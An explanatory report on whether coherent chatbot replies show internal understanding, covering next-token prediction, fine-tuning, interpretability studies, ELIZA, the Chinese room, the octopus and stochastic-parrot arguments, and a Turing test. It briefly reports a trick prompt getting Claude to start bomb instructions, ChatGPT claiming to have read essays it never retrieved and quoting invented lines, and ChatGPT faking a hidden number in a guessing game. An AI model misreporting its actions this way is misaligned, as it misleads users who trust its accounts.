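# Coherent text from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Bing as evidence of internal understanding

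## How do chatbots produce a coherent reply?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in written or spoken language. The chatbots that became famous in 2023 run on large language models, which are neural networks that calculate what is likely to come next in a text. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman called it an "early demo of what's possible" (The Decoder, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*). In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, which soon drew attention for messages declaring love to a journalist. As of December 2026, their successors often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that had been open for decades.

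Many users concluded from their conversations with chatbots that the software understood them. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a survey that asked 480 language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense"; 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Much of the argument depends on how chatbots produce their replies.

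### From text to the next token

OpenAI's documentation page *Conversation state* uses a knock-knock joke as its example. The user types "knock knock.", the chatbot answers "Who's there?", and the user types "Orange.", so the next line should be "Orange who?"

Software first splits the opening message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the network looks up a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. In GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, the vector has 12,288 entries and the stack has 96 layers, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

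Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The second combines that information and adds to it. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, illustrate this with the words "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where the second part joins the two names and adds that this person plays basketball. Attention in a later layer carries that fact to "plays", where the network uses it to predict "basketball". The numbers the network computes along the way are its internal states, or activations, and they differ with every text. The network's weights, 175 billion of them in GPT-3, stay fixed after training and are the same for every user.

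After the last layer, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose that after "knock knock." there were only three candidates, "Who" with a score of 5, "Come" with 3 and "Orange" with 1. Their probabilities would be about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It might draw "Who", then "'s", then "there", continuing until it draws a special marker that ends the turn.

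### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The network's weights start out random. In the first stage of training, pretraining, its only task is next-token prediction, which means giving a probability to each possible next token after a stretch of existing text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With the figures above, the penalty is 0.14 if the text continues with "Who" and 4.14 if it continues with "Orange". After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in this way, with no separate instruction about what a joke or a question is.

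A pretrained network continues texts, and conversation is only one kind of text. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) points out that a question followed directly by its answer is not an especially likely sequence of words, whereas a script with named speakers is. Developers therefore placed a hidden preface before the user's question. It described a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI agent and included a few sample exchanges. The full prompt ended with the agent's name and a colon, so the most likely continuation was an answer.

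Fine-tuning, a second round of training on a much smaller and chosen set of data, makes this behaviour the default. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the recipe that OpenAI applied to GPT-3 with the help of 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the network learned to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
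2. The contractors ranked several of the network's own answers to the same prompt. From rankings on 33,000 prompts the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer.
3. An algorithm adjusted the language model so that its answers to another 31,000 prompts earned a high score from the reward model.

The contractors preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had less than a hundredth as many weights. OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same method, adding conversations in which human trainers wrote both sides.

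The second and third steps train the model on how good a reply seems to a reader, which matters when judging understanding from replies. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI acknowledged that this stage had "no source of truth" and that trainers favoured longer answers that looked more comprehensive. A correct answer is more likely to please a careful reader, so the training may well reward comprehension too. But a well-written reply is weaker evidence of understanding when training on thousands of prompts has pushed the model towards such replies.

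### What lasts from one turn to the next

Suppose a user types "Knock knock", the chatbot replies "Who's there?", and the user types "Orange." The network has no memory of the first exchange. Each request is "independent and stateless", in the words of OpenAI's documentation, so the program sends the entire transcript again with the new word added. Without the earlier lines, the network might respond to "Orange." with a remark about fruit. The second reply can come from a different machine in a different city. Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, compare the input to a theatre script with tags that mark who is speaking. In the early-2024 systems they describe, the model was inactive between turns.

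Providers keep some computations to save time. Attention works by matching numbers attached to the current token against numbers for each earlier one, and a server can keep the earlier tokens' numbers in a cache. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) stress in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that the contents of this cache follow entirely from the tokens and the fixed weights. If the provider deletes the cache, the network can rebuild it from the transcript, apart from tiny rounding differences. Many newer models also write out private reasoning before they reply. Some services discard that text after each turn, and others feed it back in with the rest of the transcript.

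*Position* (2025), a critique of treating language-model agents like ordinary agents, grants that these models can construct representations of a world but objects that they lack the lasting state that gives ordinary agents continuity. The philosopher Jonathan Birch goes further, arguing that the impression of a persisting partner in the conversation is an illusion because only the transcript and the shared weights connect one step to the next. Schmidt (2023) drew a similar lesson in *You've never talked to a language model*, written during the week of the Bing affair. He argued that the model is good at working out what state a conversation is in but is not one of the participants. Similarly, if the board is turned round in the middle of a game between two chess engines, each engine will carry on with the other's pieces.

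Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch that even if the transcript is all that needs to last, what the network computes from it is far richer than the words. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate attention links (8 attention units in each of 80 layers, reaching back to 100 earlier tokens), and each link carries 128 numbers.

The quantity of numbers inside a model does not show that they mean anything. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an internal state that researchers could interpret. They had the model Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". An internal state for "rabbit" was active before the second line began, and the line ended in that word. The researchers then made an intervention, deliberately changing the state to see whether the output would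 change as predicted. The state did affect the ending. The line ended in "habit" when they subtracted "rabbit", and in "green" when they put "green" in its place.

The finding does not hold for every model. *Where's the Plan?*, by Ma and Rui, tested the same kind of couplet on three other model families. Information about the coming rhyme was present at the line break in all three, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, used it to write the next line. Finding information in a network's internal states therefore does not by itself show that the network uses it.

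The two camps largely agree on the mechanics but emphasize different parts of them. Statelessness bears on whether anything persists between turns. It leaves open how much the network works out each time it processes the transcript, which seems to matter more for understanding a conversation.

### Coherence at different ranges

A text or conversation is coherent when its parts fit together in topic, reference and logical connection. It can be coherent over short passages but lose coherence over longer ones.

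A sentence is coherent when its words fit together. In "The vase broke because the cat had pushed it", "it" refers to the vase and the push explains the break. Anthropic's researchers found internal states in Claude that promote this kind of fit. After a trick prompt led Claude to start giving bomb-making instructions, these states helped keep the sentence going to its grammatical end, and Claude refused only in the next sentence.

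A reply has to fit the message before it, as "Orange who?" does in a knock-knock joke, but a reply that fits can still be nonsense. In an example from OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT, a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT answered that he had come in 2015 and was very excited to be there. The reply is on topic and "he" refers to Columbus, but the history is absurd. Given the same request, ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506 and then offered to imagine the visit.

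Over a whole conversation, each reply must also be consistent with everything said before. Kocakir and Ugurdag tested this in November 2026 with five games of Bulls-and-Cows against ChatGPT Voice. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and, after each guess, reports how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but misplaced. ChatGPT, as host, said each time that it had picked a number. Its first few scores were compatible with one another and narrowed the possibilities as fast as an honest host's would. But in every game, somewhere between the fourth and seventh turn, it gave a score that left no number consistent with all its scores. In one game, the first six scores left 73685 as the only possibility. The experimenters guessed 73685, and ChatGPT told them that two digits were right. When they asked for its number at the end, it named 34785, which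 contradicted five of its seven scores.

Each of ChatGPT Voice's replies in the guessing games looked fine on its own, but the number had never been in the transcript, so there was nothing to check a new guess against. Kocakir and Ugurdag conclude that a choice the model does not write down leaves no trace anywhere in the hardware. This is slightly too strong, because the rhyme experiment shows a network selecting a word before writing it, and the network would compute much the same state again from the same text. A number determined by the opening words could persist in the same way. ChatGPT Voice showed no sign of having such a number, but five games in Turkish on one day are a small sample.

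### From good output to understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer observe that people who credit language models with understanding rely on the models' performance, including readers' own judgement of how good the text is. The best-known argument of this kind is "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", published in March 2023 by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft. BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023) reported that they had worked for six months with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 while integrating it with Bing.

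Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 problems and judged its answers. One problem asked for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Metz, in *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, reports that GPT-4 startled the researchers when it suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows with space between them. *Understanding AI* (2024) explains that, to rule out recall, the researchers combined subjects in many of the tests in ways that the training data almost certainly did not contain. Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance* quotes Bubeck as saying that the system "really feels like intelligence".

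The novelty of the problems counts against plain copying. It does not reveal what took the place of copying, since the team argued from GPT-4's answers and not from its internal states. Nor could outsiders repeat the tests, because the public never had that version of the model. Spelled out for a conversation, the inference from output to understanding runs as follows:

1. The chatbot's replies are coherent within sentences, between neighbouring turns and over whole conversations, including on matters that its training data did not cover.
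2. A system cannot produce such replies by copying or by shallow word statistics. It has to keep track of what the conversation is about and what the parties have said.
3. The network therefore computes internal states that carry this information, and it uses them to choose its tokens. Such states are representations.
4. A system that forms and uses such representations understands the conversation.
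5. The chatbot understands the conversation.

Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models*, revised in February 2023, argues against the fourth step. Unlike critics who called language models "stochastic parrots" and doubted that there was anything behind the words, Shanahan allows that training may produce elaborate internal mechanisms. He objects that a bare language model has no access to any reality against which it could check its words. A simple chatbot built on such a model has no such access either. If the model completes "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi", it has captured which word tends to follow, which in his view is different from knowing where Burundi is.

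Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, denies that his argument means a next-token predictor can never have beliefs, as some readers had concluded. He was asking when a word like "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks it becomes more appropriate as a system gains vision, the ability to retrieve web pages or run code, and eventually a body. By that standard, his objection applies more strongly to the ChatGPT of 2022, which had no internet access, than to a chatbot that can look things up.

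## What would count as understanding a conversation?

The 2022 survey asked whether a model trained only on text could understand language, but it did not define understanding. Judging by the arguments Mitchell and Krakauer collected, people in the debate often meant different things by the word. A Google researcher who found the chatbot LaMDA a convincing conversationalist credited such systems with understanding "a wide range of concepts". Others argued that meaning arises from the roles concepts play in relation to one another, and that language models capture much of this. Opponents replied that a network trained on text learns the form of language but not its meaning. They also pointed out that a model can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt a tickle. Mitchell and Krakauer tied humanlike understanding to concepts, by which they meant mental models of things, situations and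 oneself that include knowledge of causes. They judged that the language models of 2022 lacked such understanding.

These arguments bear on four separate claims. Imagine that a user who is planning a trip asks a chatbot when the orange bridge in San Francisco opened, and it replies, "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937." Someone who says that the chatbot understood the question could mean any of the following:

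1. The reply is a meaningful English sentence, and a true one.
2. The chatbot reliably gives good answers to questions of this kind.
3. The network's internal states represented the bridge, and the network used them to produce the reply.
4. The chatbot consciously grasped what the question meant.

### Whether the sentences mean anything

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between linguistic expressions and communicative intents. A communicative intent is what a speaker uses an expression to convey about something outside language, and understanding the expression means recovering that intent. Pretraining supplies only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained on nothing else cannot learn meaning. They imagine a network that has studied English text and, separately, a large set of unlabelled photographs, and is then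 shown a photograph and asked how many dogs in it are jumping. They admit that the test is unfair and use it to show that nothing in the training linked the word "dog" to anything in a picture.

Their argument applies most clearly to a network that has only been pretrained. They accept that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from text supplemented with other information, such as reading tests with the answers marked. The human rankings used to fine-tune ChatGPT arguably supply such information too, since they reflect what people wanted from a reply.

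Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that a sentence can have its ordinary meaning without any intent behind it. They start from three statements that cannot all be true:

- Chatbot output is meaningful.
- Output is meaningful only if whatever produced it had communicative intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the output is meaningful, as their title, *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, suggests. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever hold that ChatGPT has intentions and a full mental life. Stone and Stojnić reject the link between meaning and intentions because they think it doesn't hold even for people.

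One argument that a sentence can mean something its speaker didn't intend relies on slips of the tongue. Someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae might accidentally say that rats do. The speaker never intended the word "rats", yet the sentence is false and would lose a point in a quiz. It must therefore have a meaning, because a meaningless sentence could not be false.

Stone and Stojnić argue that words carry meaning because of their history. English has two words spelled "racket", one for sports equipment and one for noise, each passed down through its own chain of speakers. A person utters one or the other depending on which entry in their mental vocabulary triggered the utterance. A language model gets its words from the same chains through its training text. Training also makes the model's internal states for the two words differ, since "tennis" tends to appear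 near one and "din" near the other. Stone and Stojnić compare the model to a chess program, which makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

Stone and Stojnić extend the argument to words whose reference depends on context. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence lists two similar events. They argue that rules of the language determine the referent, based on how the parts of the text connect, whereas many philosophers hold that the speaker's intention does. If Stone and Stojnić are right, much of what makes a text coherent is a property of the text itself, whatever produced it.

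The slip of the tongue is weaker evidence than they suggest. The speaker usually intends their words, so meaning might still depend on intentions in general, even if not on every occasion. But this would not rule out meaningful chatbot output, because the chatbot's words come from a community of people who have such intentions.

Stone and Stojnić then imagine three systems that produce exactly the same conversation. In the first, human workers secretly write the replies. In the second, a simple program finds relevant passages and joins them with light paraphrasing. The third is a neural network. The sentences have the same meaning and are equally true or false in all three cases. Since the systems have almost nothing in common internally, the quality of the language does not reveal the state of the system that produced it.

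In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT which of her essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT replied that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had not written, although it had not retrieved the essays. Calling the reply false assumes that its words had a meaning, but does not imply that ChatGPT had read anything.

Bender and Koller's view conflicts with Stone and Stojnić's less than it appears to. Bender and Koller ask what a system needs to work out what a speaker means, whereas Stone and Stojnić ask what a sentence needs to have a meaning. A chatbot could produce true sentences about dogs without being able to work out what anyone means by them. Stone and Stojnić's view directly conflicts with a 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", in which Bender and other colleagues called the apparent meaning of such output an illusion.

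### Whether the chatbot is competent

*Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding by behaviour. A domain is a set of questions, and a system understands the domain if it can answer them satisfactorily. For the trip, the questions might include who is coming, where they will meet and what happens if it rains. Any interesting domain has too many questions to ask them all, so a tester has to sample them. Asking for explanations helps, because a good explanation in effect answers many similar questions.

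A sample can still mislead. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an earlier language model, came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments. In one item, the argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model had to choose which statement fit this argument, that car theft is a felony or that it is not. Researchers found that words such as "not" in the two options helped predict the right answer. When they removed this clue from the test, BERT's score fell to roughly chance.

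A defender of the behavioural definition can reply that BERT failed questions that belonged to the domain all along, so it never met the definition. But someone had to suspect the shortcut before testing for it, and Mitchell and Krakauer warn that much larger models can pick up correlations that no person would notice. Researchers can also examine the network's internal states to find out how it reaches its answers.

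### Three tiers of internal understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding something means grasping connections. They distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a network's internal states connect, and the trip can illustrate each tier.

Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. The user might write "the orange bridge in San Francisco", then "the Golden Gate", and later attach a photograph. A network with a concept of the bridge has one internal state that responds to all three. That state should also respond more strongly to that bridge than to anything else, or it might stand for bridges or landmarks in general. Beckmann and Queloz also require the state to help cause what the network writes about the bridge. Claude 3 Sonnet had such a state. When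 researchers forced it far above its normal level, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

State-of-the-world understanding means connecting things into facts and, in its more demanding form, updating those facts as they change. The network's weights can permanently store the year the bridge opened. But if a user says that a friend, Ana, is staying in Oakland and later says she has moved to a hotel near the bridge, the chatbot has to use the new address when giving directions for picking her up. Beckmann and Queloz's main evidence of updating comes from a small network that tracked the board in the game of Othello. They caution that a 64-square board is far more limited than the open-ended world.

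Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. If Ana's bus leaves at nine and takes five hours, a chatbot should say that she arrives at two. A network could have memorized that sum, or it could have a procedure that works for any departure time and trip length. Beckmann and Queloz's example is a small network that learned this kind of wrap-around addition. It first memorized its training sums. After about 10,000 passes through them, it developed a general method that also solved sums outside its training data.

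A network that reaches a higher tier still uses cruder methods. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of memorized text, shallow cues and more principled mechanisms, many of which run at the same time. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and favours sports in general, while another responds to the name and favours basketball. These pathways support each other, but mechanisms can also compete. Studies of logical inference found a mechanism that correctly processes the form of an argument. But other mechanisms responded to how plausible the statements were, so the model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than a valid one about apples being fruit.

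Even when researchers find a good mechanism in a network, they still have to show that it produced the reply in question. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people also rely on mental shortcuts, but argue that people can override them and look for a few principles that explain a lot, whereas language models seem to lack any central control. This difference may be smaller for newer models that reason at length before they reply.

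### What the parties take each other to accept

The tiers concern the things people talk about, but following a conversation also means keeping track of the people talking. The psychologist Herbert Clark defined two people's common ground as "the sum of their mutual, common or joint knowledge, beliefs and suppositions", a definition that *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots* (2023) applies to chatbots. Some common ground comes from belonging to the same culture or profession, and some from shared experiences. In *Finding Common Ground* (2023), Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues describe it as layered, containing what the speaker believes, and believes that the audience believes, and so on.

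Suppose the chatbot proposes visiting the bridge on Tuesday and the user answers, "Ana is only free on Wednesday." A record of the words contains both days. A record of the situation adds that Ana isn't free on Tuesday. A record of the common ground adds that the user has turned down the chatbot's proposal without saying no. People also accept proposals without saying so. If the user had instead asked where to have lunch on Tuesday, the chatbot could have assumed the day was agreed until something suggested otherwise. *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference* models acceptance as an assumption that later evidence can overturn.

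Common ground can also differ from the facts. If the user believes a ferry runs on Sundays but the timetable shows none, a helpful reply depends on both the timetable and the user's mistake. Markowska and colleagues therefore track each speaker's view of each statement in a conversation separately. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that each person carries their own version of the common ground, and the versions need only match well enough for the conversation to work.

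Some philosophers think a speaker must do this kind of tracking to assert anything. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) count this requirement among the serious objections to the idea that chatbots make assertions, because the tracking seems to require reasoning about other minds. They propose a middle category, "proto-assertion", based on how children come to make assertions. It is harder to settle whether a chatbot can fully share common ground with someone than whether its internal states hold a record of that common ground, rebuilt from the transcript at each turn.

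### What internal evidence can settle

Evidence from inside a network can most directly settle whether the network represents the subject of a conversation and uses that representation in its replies. It can also help explain why a chatbot is competent and predict where it will fail, although only tests of the chatbot's behaviour can establish that it is competent. According to Stone and Stojnić, a system needs to do little more internally than select words in the right way for its output to be meaningful.

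*Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) asks readers to imagine a being that differs from a person only in lacking conscious experience, and to decide whether it understands anything. A reader who answers no treats consciousness as a condition of understanding. Internal evidence could not settle the question for that reader, because the being and the person would have the same internal states. A theory that tied consciousness to particular kinds of processing would make such evidence relevant, but researchers would first need good reason to accept the theory.

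Whether language models understand therefore depends on what counts as understanding, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes an account that can be tested with evidence from inside a system. On this account, a system understands some property of a thing when it has an internal model that captures real regularities in the thing, stays reliably connected to it and supports good predictions. Such understanding comes in degrees. Freeborn separates the question of whether language models understand language from whether this gives them an understanding of the world.

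In the rest of this report, a chatbot understands a conversation to the extent that its internal states track both the situation described and the conversation itself, and cause its replies. This definition is close to Freeborn's. In the trip example, the state representing Ana's location should change when she moves to the hotel, and another state should record that the user has turned down Tuesday. If researchers reset the first state to Oakland without changing the transcript, the chatbot should give directions from Oakland.

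## Can a system converse coherently without understanding?

Inferring understanding from good output relies on the claim that neither copying nor shallow word statistics can produce a coherent conversation. Critics answer with counterexamples in which a system talks sensibly although nothing in it understands the conversation. Most of these are thought experiments, but one, ELIZA, was a real program.

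### ELIZA

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes it as the first language program built for interacting with people. ELIZA looks for keywords in the user's sentence, and each keyword has its own templates. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, gives the template (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each 0 stands for any number of words. It goes with the rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), in which 3 stands for the third part of the user's sentence. If the user types "It seems that you hate me", the program takes these steps:

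1. It finds the keyword "you" and tries the templates that belong to it.
2. It splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
3. It throws away the first part and puts "hate" into the rule.
4. It prints "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU".

The rule doesn't depend on the meaning of "hate". It would also turn "The letter you sent reached me" into "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I SENT REACHED YOU".

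In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user mentions early on that their boyfriend made them come here. Much later, the user answers "Bullies" when prompted for what else comes to mind about their father. ELIZA's next question is whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend. The program output this question because it found no keyword in "Bullies" and fell back on a reply based on the earlier sentence, even though the question reads like a therapist's insight.

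Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the role of a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum noted that users credited ELIZA with knowledge and insight in the same way, and called this "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". The tendency to see a mind behind simple software later became known as the ELIZA effect.

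ELIZA shows that a very simple program can hold a conversation that seems coherent, at least when it only has to keep the other person talking. It is a poor model of a chatbot that has to give answers. Its users could not type a question mark, because the computer treated it as a command to delete the line.

### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a closed room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which Searle cannot read. He matches the characters' shapes against the rulebook, follows its instructions and passes out other characters, which the people outside read as fluent answers. Searle argued that a computer also handles symbols by their shape, so running a program can never be enough for understanding.

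According to the "systems reply", any understanding would belong to the whole system of person, rulebook and notes, and Searle is only one component of it. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and that he would then be the whole system but still not know any Chinese. Defenders of the reply think his head would then contain two systems, one of which understands Chinese without his being able to tell.

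Searle's ignorance of Chinese is weaker evidence against understanding when the system is as large as a real language model. GPT-3 uses each of its 175 billion weights roughly once per token. A person doing one multiplication per second would need about 5,500 years to produce one token. It's hard to have reliable intuitions about such a system, and what the person knows seems a poor guide to whether the system understands.

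The thought experiment also doesn't specify what the rulebook contains. It might contain templates like ELIZA's, or it might tell Searle to keep a note of where each person in the conversation is, update it when somebody moves, and consult it before giving directions. With the second kind of rulebook, the room would track the situation, and its notes would help cause its replies. Searle meant his argument to cover every possible rulebook, so he would deny that even this amounts to understanding. He disputes that representations are enough for understanding, but the Chinese room gives no reason to think that a system could converse well without any representations.

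### A table of every conversation

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could talk about any subject just by searching a list. (Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had outlined the idea in 1956.) The machine's programmers list every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When the user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system arrives at its answers.

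A calculation shows how large the list would be. GPT-3's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the number of possible exchanges of 100 tokens is:

50,000^100 = 5^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^470

Most of the 10^470 possible sequences of 100 tokens are gibberish, and a chatbot needs only one reply to anything a user might say. If the user writes half of the tokens and only ten tokens would make sense at each step, there are still 10^50 possible conversations. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so that is more than 10^38 conversations for every weight. Its 300 billion tokens of training text contain at most 300 billion stretches of 100 tokens, so nearly all of these conversations would be new to the model.

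GPT-3 therefore can't work by storing every conversation. Block could accept this, since he wanted to show only that good conversation does not logically guarantee intelligence. A machine that could never be built is enough to show that. But anyone judging a real chatbot can set his machine aside.

The number of possible conversations does not rule out a large collection of shallow rules, because one rule can cover far more cases than one list entry. A single ELIZA template with ten words in its blanks matches about 10^47 sentences if the vocabulary has 50,000 words. If each such rule took up a thousand weights, GPT-3 would have room for 175 million of them. However, nobody has shown that this many rules could keep a long conversation coherent.

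### The octopus

Bender and Koller argue that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone, and they illustrate their view with a story. Elizabeth Weil calls their article "the octopus paper" in her 2023 profile of Bender for New York magazine.

Bender and Koller imagine two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a home-made catapult for coconuts, it can reply convincingly with a compliment. But when a bear attacks and A, who has only some sticks, asks how to make a weapon, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Much like Weizenbaum, Bender and Koller explain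 the octopus's earlier success by saying that A was the one making sense of the replies.

Bender and Koller's bear-attack example has not predicted chatbots' behavior well, since current systems readily give advice about bears. The octopus in the example had overheard only two islanders, whereas a chatbot's training text includes much survival advice. A critic can reasonably say that the chatbot is passing on what somebody else wrote. A harder test would be an emergency that nobody has written about, where the chatbot has to work out how to use the available objects.

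The story is also meant to show that the octopus doesn't know what its words refer to, however useful its advice may be. In a commentary on Weil's profile *You Are Not a Parrot*, Stephen Downes likens the octopus to the Chinese room and objects that both arguments assume what they are supposed to prove. He argues that if human thought takes place in a neural network, then it too is a matter of probable responses to familiar patterns. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats "it's only statistics" as decisive. But it does not show that a language model has learned the same things as a person, because two statistical networks can represent very different things.

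### Stochastic parrots

Bender returned to the subject in 2021 with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (not the Mitchell of Mitchell and Krakauer). They called a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means that chance plays a part in its output). The blog post *Artificial nor intelligent* quotes their definition of a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning.

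"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) argues that a language model produces text without any communicative intent, model of the world, or model of the reader's state of mind. On this view, the reader supplies the coherence, because people read the text as they read everything else, using their own competence in the language and assuming that somebody meant something by it.

Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through the passage line by line and largely sympathizes with it, but finds parts of it hard to accept. The passage says that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio points out that much of the internet consists of people doing just that, although he thinks the data capture the form of the exchange but not the intent. He has the most trouble accepting that the text isn't based on any model of the reader, because companies use human feedback to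 tune their systems to an imagined reader. He is less impressed by chatbots that can look things up. A model that checks a timetable receives the train's position as more text, which he thinks changes little about meaning. Shanahan, by contrast, thinks that connecting a model to outside sources in this way makes it more appropriate to speak of beliefs.

In a March 2026 post quoted in Duke AI Health's *Friday Roundup* (2026), Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, clarified that AI in general is "not 'just a stochastic parrot'". Many current systems combine a language model with hand-written rules, deterministic programs and models that don't process language. Her clarification narrows what the label applies to but doesn't withdraw it. The parrot argument was about language models, so it doesn't apply to a calculator that a chatbot uses to do a sum. But a language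 model usually still chooses the words of the reply, so the dispute about conversation is largely unchanged.

Bender has conceded less. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) write that AI "does not actually answer your questions", and that describing it in human terms hides the limits of what they call probabilistic automation. Their June follow-up, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, advises writers to describe what people use a system to do and to avoid metaphors about cognition. The headline of a February El País interview, which Bender lists in *Media*, quotes her and Alex Hanna as saying that people imagine a mind behind AI text when there are only numbers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) adds that the label "AI" lumps together protein folding, chess and programs that produce "apparently coherent text".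 She argues that this creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly, when the systems are separate and purpose-built.

A single language model can now converse, translate, write software and prove theorems, so the last point fits language models badly, though it is right about chess and protein-folding programs. The remark about numbers is true of every neural network and leaves open what the numbers represent. The process is "probabilistic" only at the sampling step, after the network has computed its scores. If anything in the process deserves to be called understanding, it would be in how the network computes those scores, which the word "stochastic" doesn't describe.

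Readers do supply some of the coherence they find in a chatbot's text, as ELIZA's users demonstrated. But they cannot supply all of it. For example, a reader's goodwill cannot make ChatGPT Voice's scores in the guessing games consistent with each other. And if coherence came entirely from the reader, the same readers should find any two programs about equally convincing.

### A Turing test with ELIZA in it

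In 2025, Bender and Bubeck debated whether chatbots really understand at an event held by the Computer History Museum, which describes it in *Parrots vs. Sparks*. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) compared people's reactions to old and new chatbots using the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person.

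Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes. The machine was ELIZA or one of three language models. Some models received only a basic prompt, which told them to convince the judge that they were human and gave some background information. Others were also told to play a shy, slightly nerdy 19-year-old who uses slang, usually writes fewer than five words and never ends a sentence with a full stop. The analysis covered 1,023 games. A judge who guessed at random would pick the machine half the time.

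| Machine | Prompt | Students picked it | Prolific workers picked it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | none | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

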